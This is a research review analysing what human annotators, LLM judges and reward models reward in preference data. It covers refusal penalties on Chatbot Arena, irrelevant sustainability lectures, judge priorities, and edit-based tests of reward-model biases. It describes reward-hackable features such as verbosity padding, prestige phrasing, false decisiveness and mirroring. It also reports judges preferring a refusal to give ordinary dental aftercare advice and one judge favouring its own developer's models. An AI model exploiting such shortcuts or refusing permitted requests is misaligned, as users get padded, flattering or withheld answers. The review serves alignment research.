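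The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is a concern for anyone training on the data. Annotators may have wanted an answer only where one was possible, but a model could learn never to sound unsure. Movva and colleagues note that this would fit earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models overconfident.

### Refusals on the Arena

Refusal predicted Arena votes more strongly than any other feature. The researchers read the pairs on which this feature was most active and typically found that one response declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

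The −31 probably understates how badly an outright refusal does. An LLM judge found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of the Arena pairs, but the refusal unit is active in 16%. At least two-fifths of the pairs where the unit is active therefore contain no explicit refusal, which presumably dilutes the effect. In *Feedback Forensics*, where a judge looked for refusals directly, the refusing response lost about seven times out of eight.

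A second unit, described as "no sexual or intimate roleplay/descriptions", has an effect of −14. The effect remained when Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal unit, and again when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. They conclude that voters' dislike of refusals can't be the only reason toxic responses won.

The full list of Arena features makes me less sure that voters rewarded sexual content as such. Another unit on the list, described as "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", has an effect of only +1. If both descriptions were accurate, I would expect both effects to be large. More likely, the two units respond to different kinds of prompt or scene, and the short descriptions don't show how they differ.

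### Relabelling a thousand votes

To test whether changing these votes would make models safer, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs on which the refusal unit was most active. They then trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

With the original labels, the reward model learned to prefer unsafe responses and got 8.9% of the safety questions right, where guessing would get 25%. After 1,000 label swaps, its accuracy rose to 46.2%. Changes in its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction-following, were within the margin of error.

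This experiment shows that the unit can be used to find labels that affect the trained model. The researchers changed the labels and kept the rest of the procedure fixed, so the result is causal evidence about training, which a regression coefficient does not provide. However, they report no comparison with a simpler way of choosing the labels, such as searching the responses for "I can't assist with that", so the experiment does not show that an SAE is necessary.

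It also can't show why people voted as they did. They may have wanted the forbidden content, disliked being lectured, or preferred any story to an apology. In each case, the same votes would train the same reward model, and the same swaps would repair it. *From Weights to Words* illustrates this problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, because we know something about students. A standard preference model doesn't include that knowledge, so both differences remain plausible reasons. A refusal also differs from the other response in many ways at once, since it's short and apologetic and contains nothing the user asked for.

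Whether a vote needs correcting can't be determined from the unit. One published example is a request for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who, the prompt hints, has eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy and the other declined. The study counts the comedy as unsafe, but some developers would consider the refusal worse.

The same swaps also change the Arena's rankings. After recalculation, the ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro after gaining 112 points, enough to raise an even chance of beating an opponent to 66%. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models near the top tended to lose more, which suggests that they refused less often. Each swap gives the refusing model a win, so the new ranking necessarily favours models that refuse more. It shows how much these votes affected the old ranking,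 but it doesn't establish which model people would find better.

### Why sustainability lost

Responses in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were indifferent to the environment, partly because 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, but mainly because the users in the examples were lectured about sustainability when they hadn't asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and was told to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website, and the response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

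Other features in the same dataset support this explanation. Responses gained 20 points for not emphasising community, 19 for not emphasising technology, and 14 for avoiding an economic framing, and lost 25 for cultural or spiritual reflections. The annotators are unlikely to have been hostile to all of these subjects. More plausibly, the instruction to represent diverse values produced responses with a theme the user hadn't requested, and annotators preferred the response that stuck to the question. Relevance would then be the confounder, and the apparent penalty for sustainability would reflect a lack of relevance.

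Attitudes to the environment may still have played a part, because the penalty varied with annotators' politics and country, which irrelevance alone wouldn't explain. Even if the penalty came entirely from irrelevance, a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability in general, including when a user asks how to reduce a factory's emissions. Developers could guard against this by adding prompts that ask about sustainability.

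### The same feature with opposite effects

Each SAE learns its own units, so coefficients can't be compared directly between datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini score them on 10,000 pairs from each. These regressions use GPT-5-mini's scores, which are based on the feature descriptions, instead of unit activations. This also avoids the question of whether a unit's description matches its activation.

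Several features raised the win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and the Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM that tone had the most negative effect of the features compared. A critical stance that emphasised harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment. In general, these effects had one sign on Reddit and the Arena and the opposite sign in the three datasets with recruited annotators.

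The datasets also conflict on safety. Helping with a violent or illegal request carried a 14-point penalty on HH-RLHF, and fulfilling a harmful request carried a 34-point penalty on PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas Arena voters voted against refusals. Developers often combine such datasets for training. Movva and colleagues warn that the contradictory preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard training cannot represent the disagreement.

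The change of sign may come from differences in the prompts and responses rather than in the two groups' tastes. A joke is more welcome under a light-hearted Reddit post than in a conversation about abortion, and a joke written by a person may be funnier than one written by an early chatbot. The same annotators might have produced the same reversal if they had seen both sets of conversations. The cause matters to developers because people with different tastes need different models, whereas a single model could handle both situations if it can tell them apart.

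### Differences between annotators

Community Alignment records which annotator gave each label, and some people labelled hundreds of responses. This allows each annotator *a* to have a separate coefficient for each feature *j*:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\ \tau_j^2)$$

The average across annotators is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much individuals vary around it. A large $\tau_j$ means that people disagree a lot about feature $j$.

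Annotators disagreed most about prose instead of lists, which had an average of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next largest. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The same calculation for sustainability, with an average of −0.28 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.22, suggests that about one annotator in ten favoured responses that mentioned it. Annotators differed least over responses that discussed food, where $\tau_j$ was 0.07.

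Some of the disagreement correlated with demographics. The preference for prose varied with age, gender and education, and the preference for cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics. The published tests show that groups differed, but not by how much or in which direction, so they can't support a claim such as "older people prefer paragraphs".

A model that adapted to all such differences could learn which political slant a user likes and provide more of it. To avoid this, Movva and colleagues personalised only the weight on prose versus lists. They fitted a common model to the less active annotators, then adjusted that one weight for each active annotator using 1 to 16 of the person's conversations. With 16, the AUC on the person's other conversations rose by 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in format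 helped.

The gain is small, as one might expect from changing a single weight, and a method that adapted everything would probably predict better. Adapting only selected weights gives developers control, since they can personalize the weight on paragraphs without personalizing the weights on political content. Community Alignment has too few labels per person to estimate many personal weights at once, so it is unknown how much adapting more of them would improve predictions.

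## What LLM judges reward

Each of the seven datasets had its own annotators, so if a feature made responses more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another, the cause could be either the annotators or the conversations. When the same LLM judge labels every dataset, only the conversations differ. James Wedgwood, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith took this approach in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, training a single sparse autoencoder (the small network that finds recurring differences between responses) on Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM together.

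The comparison used 27,734 pairs of responses, all to English prompts without an objectively correct answer and all from the first exchange of a conversation. For each pair, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose the response it judged better. They agreed with the human label in 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with one another in about 82%. The judges may agree more with one another because they share tastes that people lack, or because the human labels are noisier. Claude also chose the second response 61% of the time although the order was random, and features of the text can't explain that bias.

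### Readable features and predictive features

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of extracting 32 features from these pairs. Three start from the difference between the two responses' embeddings. One takes the principal components of that difference, another trains the same 32-unit autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used, and a third trains a 128-unit autoencoder and keeps the 32 units that best predict the judge's choices.

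The two supervised methods start by training a neural network to predict those choices. The network takes the embeddings of the prompt and one response, reduces them to 32 numbers, and scores the response with a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers then look for features in the 32 numbers, again with principal components and with an autoencoder.

| Method | Readable features, out of 32 | AUC across the three judges |
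|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| 32-unit autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| 128-unit autoencoder, best 32 units | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Supervised network, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised network, autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

For GPT-5.1, the supervised features had an AUC 0.31 above guessing, compared with 0.13 for the best of the others, an improvement of 138%. But at most six of the 32 supervised features had a description that passed the test, and the AUC is based on all 32, whether or not they are readable.

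On the same three sources, Movva and colleagues' autoencoders predicted human labels with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70, and their reward models reached 0.72 to 0.77. Compared with people, LLM judges therefore seem easier to predict with a flexible model but slightly harder to predict with readable features. The two studies trained different models on different samples, so the exact differences mean little. Still, most of what makes an LLM judge predictable appears to be missing from the list of readable features.

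Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the link between embeddings and judgments is too strongly nonlinear for a weighted sum of embedding differences to express. That may be right, but the supervised network also had the advantages of learning from the judge's choices and having access to the prompt. A plain logistic regression on the same inputs would help separate these explanations. The researchers mention fitting one but don't give its AUC.

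People may still be able to put the missing preferences into words. The network is trained to produce a good total score, so nothing pushes any one of its 32 numbers to stand for a single idea. The readability test is also limited because the model that checks a description sees the two responses but not the prompt. A feature that meant "gives the user what they asked for" would be readable to a person but would probably fail the test. The result shows that about twenty phrases describing the responses on their own leave out much of what drives the judges' choices. A list that also described how each response fits its prompt might do better.

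### Where the judges and people differ

The 18 readable features are still useful for comparing judges with people, because both labelled the same pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues compute the change in win rate separately for each kind of label. The formula in their appendix, like Movva and colleagues', controls only for length, although their main text says the other features are held constant. Two features about refusals can therefore both reflect the same choices.

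Some of the judges penalized refusals less than people did, which fits an earlier finding by Pasch. When a response fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing, the change in win rate was about six percentage points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. When the request was "potentially sensitive", the change was about four points lower for Claude, while the other two judges were close to people. Claude was also the only judge that marked down responses for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

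These gaps are modest. In this design a feature is active in about one in eight pairs on average, or roughly 3,500, which gives a margin of error of three to four points on the gap. The researchers also picked the features on which judges and people differed most, so a four-point gap deserves some caution.

The judges and people had opposite preferences on one feature. All three judges favoured responses that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured those that left room for flexibility and uncertainty. Another feature contrasts personal growth and resilience with emotions, empathy and spirituality. Both the judges and people preferred the emotional framing, but people penalised talk of growth by at least seven points less than the judges did. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists personal growth among the things people "tend to value".

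Wedgwood and colleagues also tried to explain why GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature about fulfilling harmful requests was active. They think this probably accounts for some of the gap. But the paper doesn't establish that the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused, or that the feature was active more often in these cases than in other pairs, and the explanation requires both.

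Judges can also share a human preference but hold it more strongly. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers to research questions when the citations were more diverse. Four LLM judges showed a stronger preference for diverse citations, with changes in win rate of 5.2 to 7.5 points. The judges had no way to verify the citations because they couldn't look up the cited works.

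### Legal advice on Reddit

In a narrower test, Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one about academic life and one about legal problems. On the academic forum, it favoured longer, more formal advice, while readers upvoted shorter, more casual comments. On the legal forum, it preferred advice about facts and formal procedures to suggestions such as installing surveillance equipment or filing a lawsuit. It also preferred detailed advice to comments that simply told the user to call the police. These two preferences were about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit readers.

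However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit labels only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and there are too many pairs for the gap to be noise. Either readers on these two forums upvote nearly the opposite of what GPT-5.1 rewards, or a processing error reversed the labels.

There is some reason to suspect that the human labels were reversed. A later study had 21 LLM judges label comments from an earlier version of the same Reddit dataset, and they agreed with the upvotes 58% of the time on average. That study covered more forums, so the comparison isn't exact. Readers also reportedly rated automated comments pointing to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. If the labels were reversed, both would have disliked these comments, which seems more natural. GPT-5.1's own preferences on the legal forum don't depend on the human labels, but the contrast with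 people does, so that contrast needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Separating perception from priorities

The later study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examines why LLM judges disagree. It distinguishes differences in *perception*, meaning which response a judge rates as having more of some attribute, from differences in *prioritisation*, meaning how much weight that attribute carries in the judge's choice.

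To measure both, they collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and had 21 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, choose the better response in each pair. The models also compared every pair on 87 attributes, one at a time and with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. A judgment counts only if the model picks the same response both times.

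The attributes range from factual accuracy and instruction adherence to humour, warmth, verbosity and sycophancy. The paper lists them all in 14 families but doesn't explain how the researchers chose them or describe any step for discovering attributes from the responses. Arnaudo and colleagues note that LLM-based approaches usually score features from a predetermined pool. The fixed list lets the researchers compare 21 judges, but it has no attribute for a preference as specific as the one about calling the police.

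The weights come from a logistic regression that predicts each judge's choices from that judge's own attribute readings. On average, it predicted 82.2% of choices correctly in pairs left out of the fit. So a longer list of attributes can predict judges' choices fairly well, although this figure can't be compared directly with Wedgwood and colleagues' AUCs because it measures accuracy and comes from different data.

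The heaviest weights explain how the list does this. A value of 4 in the table means four times the judge's average weight, ignoring signs. The second column uses each judge's own readings, and the third uses the majority reading of 19 judges, leaving out two small models that chose the second response about 80% of the time.

| Attribute | Average weight, own readings | Average weight, majority readings |
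|---|---|---|
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Final-answer correctness | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| Instruction adherence | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Hallucination rate | −2.24 | −1.49 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |

Most of these attributes are close to verdicts, like "relevant" and "truthful" on Sharma and colleagues' list. They also depend on the prompt, which the autoencoder's features leave out. The trade-off between readable and predictive features therefore partly remains, in a different form. Attributes like "strategy quality" are easy to read and predict well, but they don't tell a developer what to change in a response.

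Style attributes such as verbosity and formatting have below-average weights. The judges may still favour long answers, because the regression also includes detail, elaboration, completeness and informativeness, and the weights on these attributes can include much of the effect of length.

### How far the judges agree on attributes

When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had resolved. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, which Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus". In one example, a user asked for the best home workout routine. One response said it depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer, while the other listed exercises. The judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all 19 found the list more specific, and all 18 with a stable reading on insightfulness found the other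 response more insightful.

However, the 85.9% agreement on attributes covers only the clearest differences. When two judges chose different winners, both had a stable reading (the same answer in both orders) for only 22% of the attribute comparisons. With a single reading instead, agreement falls to 69.5%, and across all pairs the judges agree on attributes no more often (76.5%) than on the winner (76.7%). The researchers report this control in an appendix. The original comparison favours the attributes because they filtered the attribute readings for consistency but asked for the overall choice in only one order.

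The average also hides a large difference between kinds of attribute. These figures include all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
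| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges that disagree about the winner still agree about which response is longer, but they agree much less about which one is correct, and correctness has one of the largest weights. They may choose different winners because they assess the facts differently, or each judge may settle on a winner first and then rate that response as correct. In both cases the judges rate the attributes differently, so different priorities can't be the whole explanation for their disagreement. Agreement also differs between factual accuracy and hallucination rate, even though both concern false claims, so the wording of an attribute evidently affects how much consensus the method finds.

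### Do the judges have different priorities?

The fitted weights seem to be stable properties of each judge. When Cao and colleagues fitted them on two halves of the data and corrected for the smaller samples, each judge's two sets of weights correlated at 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. To check whether estimation error could produce this gap, the researchers simulated 19 judges with identical priorities, each with its own real attribute readings. The weights fitted to these simulated judges correlated at 0.944, so estimation error explains little of the variation between the real judges.

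Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, Gemma-3-27B puts empathy above correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight is on formatting. These rankings use the majority's readings for every judge. With the readings fixed in this way, the average correlation between judges was 0.575, which the researchers take as evidence that judges have different priorities even when they perceive the features the same way.

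Using the majority's readings still doesn't fully separate what a judge rewards from how it perceives the answers. Suppose a judge always chooses the answer it rates as correct, but often disagrees with the majority about which answer that is. The majority's reading of correctness will predict its choices poorly, so the regression will give correctness a small weight even though the judge chooses on correctness alone.

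Another of the paper's controls also shows that judges' readings can't be treated as interchangeable. With a judge's own readings and weights, the regression predicted 82.2% of choices (here on the data used to fit it). Using another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and using another judge's readings lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn against treating these drops as the causal shares of priorities and perception, because the two replacements aren't the same size.

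When two judges shared at least 20 stable attribute readings and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one reading conflicted. This is the most direct evidence that judges have different priorities. Leaving out the two smallest models lowers the 14.5% to about 12%, and requiring 40 shared readings instead of 20 lowers it to 7.5%. Part of the second drop may be due to which response pairs remain, because responses that differ clearly in 40 ways are unlike the rest.

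Even these cases don't isolate the effect of differing priorities. The judges might disagree about an attribute on which one of them gave no stable reading, or about something not on the list. A reading also records only which response has more of an attribute, not how much more, so two judges can agree that response A is more detailed when one considers it slightly more detailed and the other far more. The researchers mention these possibilities, along with noise, so 14.5% is better read as an upper limit on what differing priorities explain in these cases.

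### Changing the weights

If priorities differ, someone could make a judge follow a particular standard by changing only the weights. Cao and colleagues tested this by fitting new weights to each source's *reference labels*, the preferred responses recorded in the dataset. The labels came from people in nine sources, AI models in two and benchmarks in six. The researchers fitted the weights on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

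Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. In every RM-Bench pair used, the correct response was plain and the wrong one was elaborately formatted, so the regression could identify the correct response from style alone. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

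Preferences differ widely between sources. Choosing the wordier response matches the reference label 79% of the time on Nectar, whose labels come from AI, but only 27% on the PPE Best-of-K benchmark, so one set of weights couldn't suit both. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, reweighting lowered the average by 2.35 points, and Kimi-K3, the strongest judge overall, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted sum of Kimi-K3's attribute readings was worse at finding the right answer than Kimi-K3 itself had been.

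The researchers then compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which adjusts the judge model itself. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The table gives four judges' agreement with the reference labels at two budgets, 256 labels per source and the full 35,156 labels in total.

| Judge | Unadapted | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, full | Reweighted, full |
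|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better on the three Qwen models when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small number of labels gives fine-tuning little information, because each label records only which response won, not why. With more labels, fine-tuning can learn trade-offs that depend on the prompt, which a single set of weights per source can't represent. The team ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

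The two methods had the same number of labels, but reweighting had more information about each pair because it uses 174 attribute calls, while an ordinary judge gives one verdict. Combining many imperfect readings could improve agreement with the reference labels even if the judge's priorities were already right. A useful control would fit the weights to the judge's own choices and check whether that regression agrees with the reference labels more often than the judge does. Without this control, the gain can't be credited entirely to better priorities.

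For each judge and source, the researchers refitted the regression on only the six attributes with the largest weights. This preserved between 70% and 87% of the improvement from all 87 attributes. So a few words can provide most of the improvement in matching a particular dataset's labels, provided that the words are selected using those labels and include evaluative ones such as correctness.

Writing the same six attributes into the judge's prompt as criteria worked less well for three judges and equally well for the fourth. Naming an attribute doesn't specify how much weight the judge should give it. For Qwen3.5-4B, the prompt improved agreement with the labels but moved the weights inferred from its choices further from the target.

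### Seven people and twenty-three cases

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 23 pairs. The LLM judges had disagreed on 21 of them. On those 21, the people agreed about the winner 57.6% of the time and about the attributes 92.8% of the time. On one pair about stand mixers, everyone found one answer more concise and the other more vivid and better as a story, but three people preferred the first answer, three preferred the second, and one didn't choose.

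The study can't show how common this is. The researchers selected pairs whose differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes for each. Participants also chose a winner before rating the attributes, so their choice may have influenced the ratings.

In a small comparison using these cases, the majority of people and the majority of LLM judges gave the same answer to 54 of the 55 attribute questions, and the people were tied on the other. The two groups chose the same winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where the people had a majority.

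Some of the differences between people and the judges resemble those Wedgwood and colleagues found on refusals and disclaimers. When a user greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, one response played along and the other explained that it was an AI. All six people chose the role-play, but the judges favoured the correction by 12 to 9. When a user asked how to care for their mouth after a tooth extraction, people voted 4 to 2 for the response that gave advice, while the judges voted 13 to 8 for the one that declined and suggested a health professional. The advice was to floss and avoid a dry mouth, and its accuracy could explain these votes better than attitudes to refusals do.

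### What the weights describe

Cao and colleagues state that the weights describe "the judge's behavior, not its internal computation", though the names *perception* and *prioritisation* could suggest that a judge scores 87 attributes and then adds them up. Each attribute reading comes from a separate call from the one that produced the overall choice. The judge may never consider humour or terminological precision unless a prompt asks about it. A weighted sum of the attribute readings can still predict most of its choices because the attributes correlate with whatever the judge does respond to.

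The reweighting experiment leaves the language model unchanged and replaces its verdict with the output of a regression. This can be a good way to build an evaluator, since anyone can inspect and adjust the weights, but its success isn't evidence that the judge itself contains anything like those weights. The regression also mispredicts nearly one choice in five, and the judge may combine attributes differently from one prompt to the next.

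Stable weights are enough for predicting a judge's choices on similar data or for choosing between two judges, but they are less reliable for predicting what a judge will do after its instructions change. When the researchers added the six criteria to the prompt, the original attribute readings became worse at predicting the choices of all four judges. The new instructions may have changed how the judges weighed the attributes, or which response they judged to have more of each. Cao and colleagues propose collecting the readings again under the new prompt and counting how many reverse. If few did while the choices changed, that would be better evidence that a judge's weights can change separately from its readings.

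## What reward models reward

Cao and colleagues had to infer each judge's priorities from choices it had already made, as studies of human votes usually must. Researchers can test a reward model more directly, because it scores any text, costs very little to query, and gives the same text the same score every time. A researcher who suspects that it rewards bullet points can add some to an answer and score the answer again. Doing this with people would mean paying annotators to judge every edited answer.

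Scores also show small effects that are hard to see in votes, because a feature that helps a little changes the score each time but rarely changes which response wins. However, scores from different models aren't on the same scale. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that, on RewardBench 2, one of Skywork's reward models scored preferred responses an average of 10.7 points higher than rejected ones, while one of AllenAI's scored them 2.8 points higher.

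An example from *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows both the appeal of editing responses and the problem with it. The edits test whether a reward model favours responses that immediately answer the user's question, "Why can cattle fly?" One muddled response mentions that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" before denying that they can. Inserting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In a better response, moving the same statement from the beginning to the end lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8.

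The first edit made a confusing answer both clearer and more direct, so its 2.7-point gain can't all be credited to directness. The second edit kept the correct answer and had about half the effect.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this problem in *RATE*. They define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when a response gains the feature and nothing else changes:

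$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward model, *x* is the prompt, and *y*(1) and *y*(0) are the same response with and without the feature. Only one version exists, so an LLM has to write the other. But LLMs also change things besides the feature. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was told to change.

To check for such changes, Reber and colleagues had an LLM rewrite responses from HH-RLHF to the opposite sentiment and then back again. If only sentiment had changed, the second rewrite should have restored the original distribution of scores, but it didn't. They therefore compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because both have been through the LLM.

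Suppose a positive tone is worth two points and having no typos is worth one. Both original reviews below contain typos, and the first rewrite removes them.

| Original | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 2 | 1 (negative) | 3 (positive) |
| Negative review | 0 | 3 (positive) | 1 (negative) |

Comparing each original with its first rewrite puts the effect of a positive tone at one point for the first review and three for the second. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives the correct effect, two points, for both.

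Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption holds fairly well for typos, since an LLM corrects them whether it is making a review kinder or harsher.

Changes in length can easily violate the assumption behind rewriting twice. An LLM will often lengthen an answer to make it more helpful and shorten it to make it less helpful. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as helpfulness, and rewriting twice doesn't remove the difference in length. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show only that imperfect rewrites can work in some circumstances.

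The effect can also depend on which responses the researcher edits. Making unhelpful responses helpful may raise the score more than making helpful ones unhelpful lowers it. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately.

### Training a model to explain score gaps

*RATE* can only test features that someone has already named. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose the features as well. Given a prompt and two responses, with the higher-scoring one marked, the model suggests a few short explanations for the difference in score, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". He et al. call these explanations mechanisms.

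In the first stage of training, a small model, such as Qwen3-4B, learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. In the second, it proposes several features for each of 4,000 more pairs. An LLM checks that a proposed feature is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other, and picks out the phrases that express it. GPT-5.4-mini uses these phrases to make two small edits, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Training then makes the model more likely to propose features that pass.

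Testing in both directions helps guard against side effects of editing. If the editor tends to improve any text it edits, adding a feature will seem to help even when the reward model ignores that feature. But removing the feature will seem to help too, so the feature will fail the test. The test is weaker when the side effects depend on the direction of the edit, and *RATE* also has difficulty in that case.

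He and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table shows the results for FsfairX-LLaMA3, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. For the first column, an LLM gets only the feature and the two responses, and picks the response that the feature favours.

| Explainer | Feature points to the higher-scoring response | Adding it raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Passes both tests |
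|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, first stage only | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Learning from the edits helped a good deal. Nearly all of the final explanations pointed to the right response, but more than half still failed at least one test. The explainer had already seen which response scored higher, so the 91.6% does not measure prediction in the usual sense.

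Some features probably failed because the edit was poor. Others may have passed by luck, because a score change of any size counts. An edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues made some random edits but report only how an LLM graded their quality, not how often they passed.

Training on successful edits could also favour features that are hard to add without improving the response. When a user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs, the lower-scoring answer was that it has four. Adding a description of the object's physical structure to that answer raised its score by 5.7 points, while removing the description from the other answer lowered its score by only 0.7. An accurate description would probably show that a MacBook has no legs, so adding one may have corrected the answer.

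### Six suspicious features from fifty pairs

Some features that a reward model favours are reasonable, such as breaking a procedure into steps. To find the undesirable ones, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a feature only if it passed both edit tests and came from a pair where the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining features to produce a final six.

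The next table shows how each would change the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", given to a user whose earlier result was 68%. These examples are illustrations and have no scores.

| Feature | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing again in other words |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | First repeats the user's earlier result of 68% |
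| Scope broadening | Adds a remark about precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of "roughly 80–90%" |

The list is more specific than "long" or "confident", so a developer can act on it. But it is less of a discovery than it seems, because three of the six features are close to examples in the prompt for GPT-4o's original explanations. That prompt gave examples of shortcuts to look for, including unnecessary length, "prestige language" and confidence.

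About a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from datasets built around known weaknesses of reward models. One came from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2026), which starts with a predefined list of biases, measures how sensitive preference models are to each, and fine-tunes the models to correct those biases.

A feature can be a good reason for a reward model's score even when the model disagrees with the human label. For example, people may have rejected a clear, thorough answer because it contained a factual error. The reward model could have missed the error while correctly rewarding the answer's thoroughness.

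### Does training against the six features help?

To reduce the reward model's reliance on these features, He and colleagues had GPT-4o insert them into rejected responses. A second GPT-4o call checked that the preferred response was still better and didn't contain the feature. This left 775 pairs for RM-Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. They did the same for the other two reward models, using the features found for each. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

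| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
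| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

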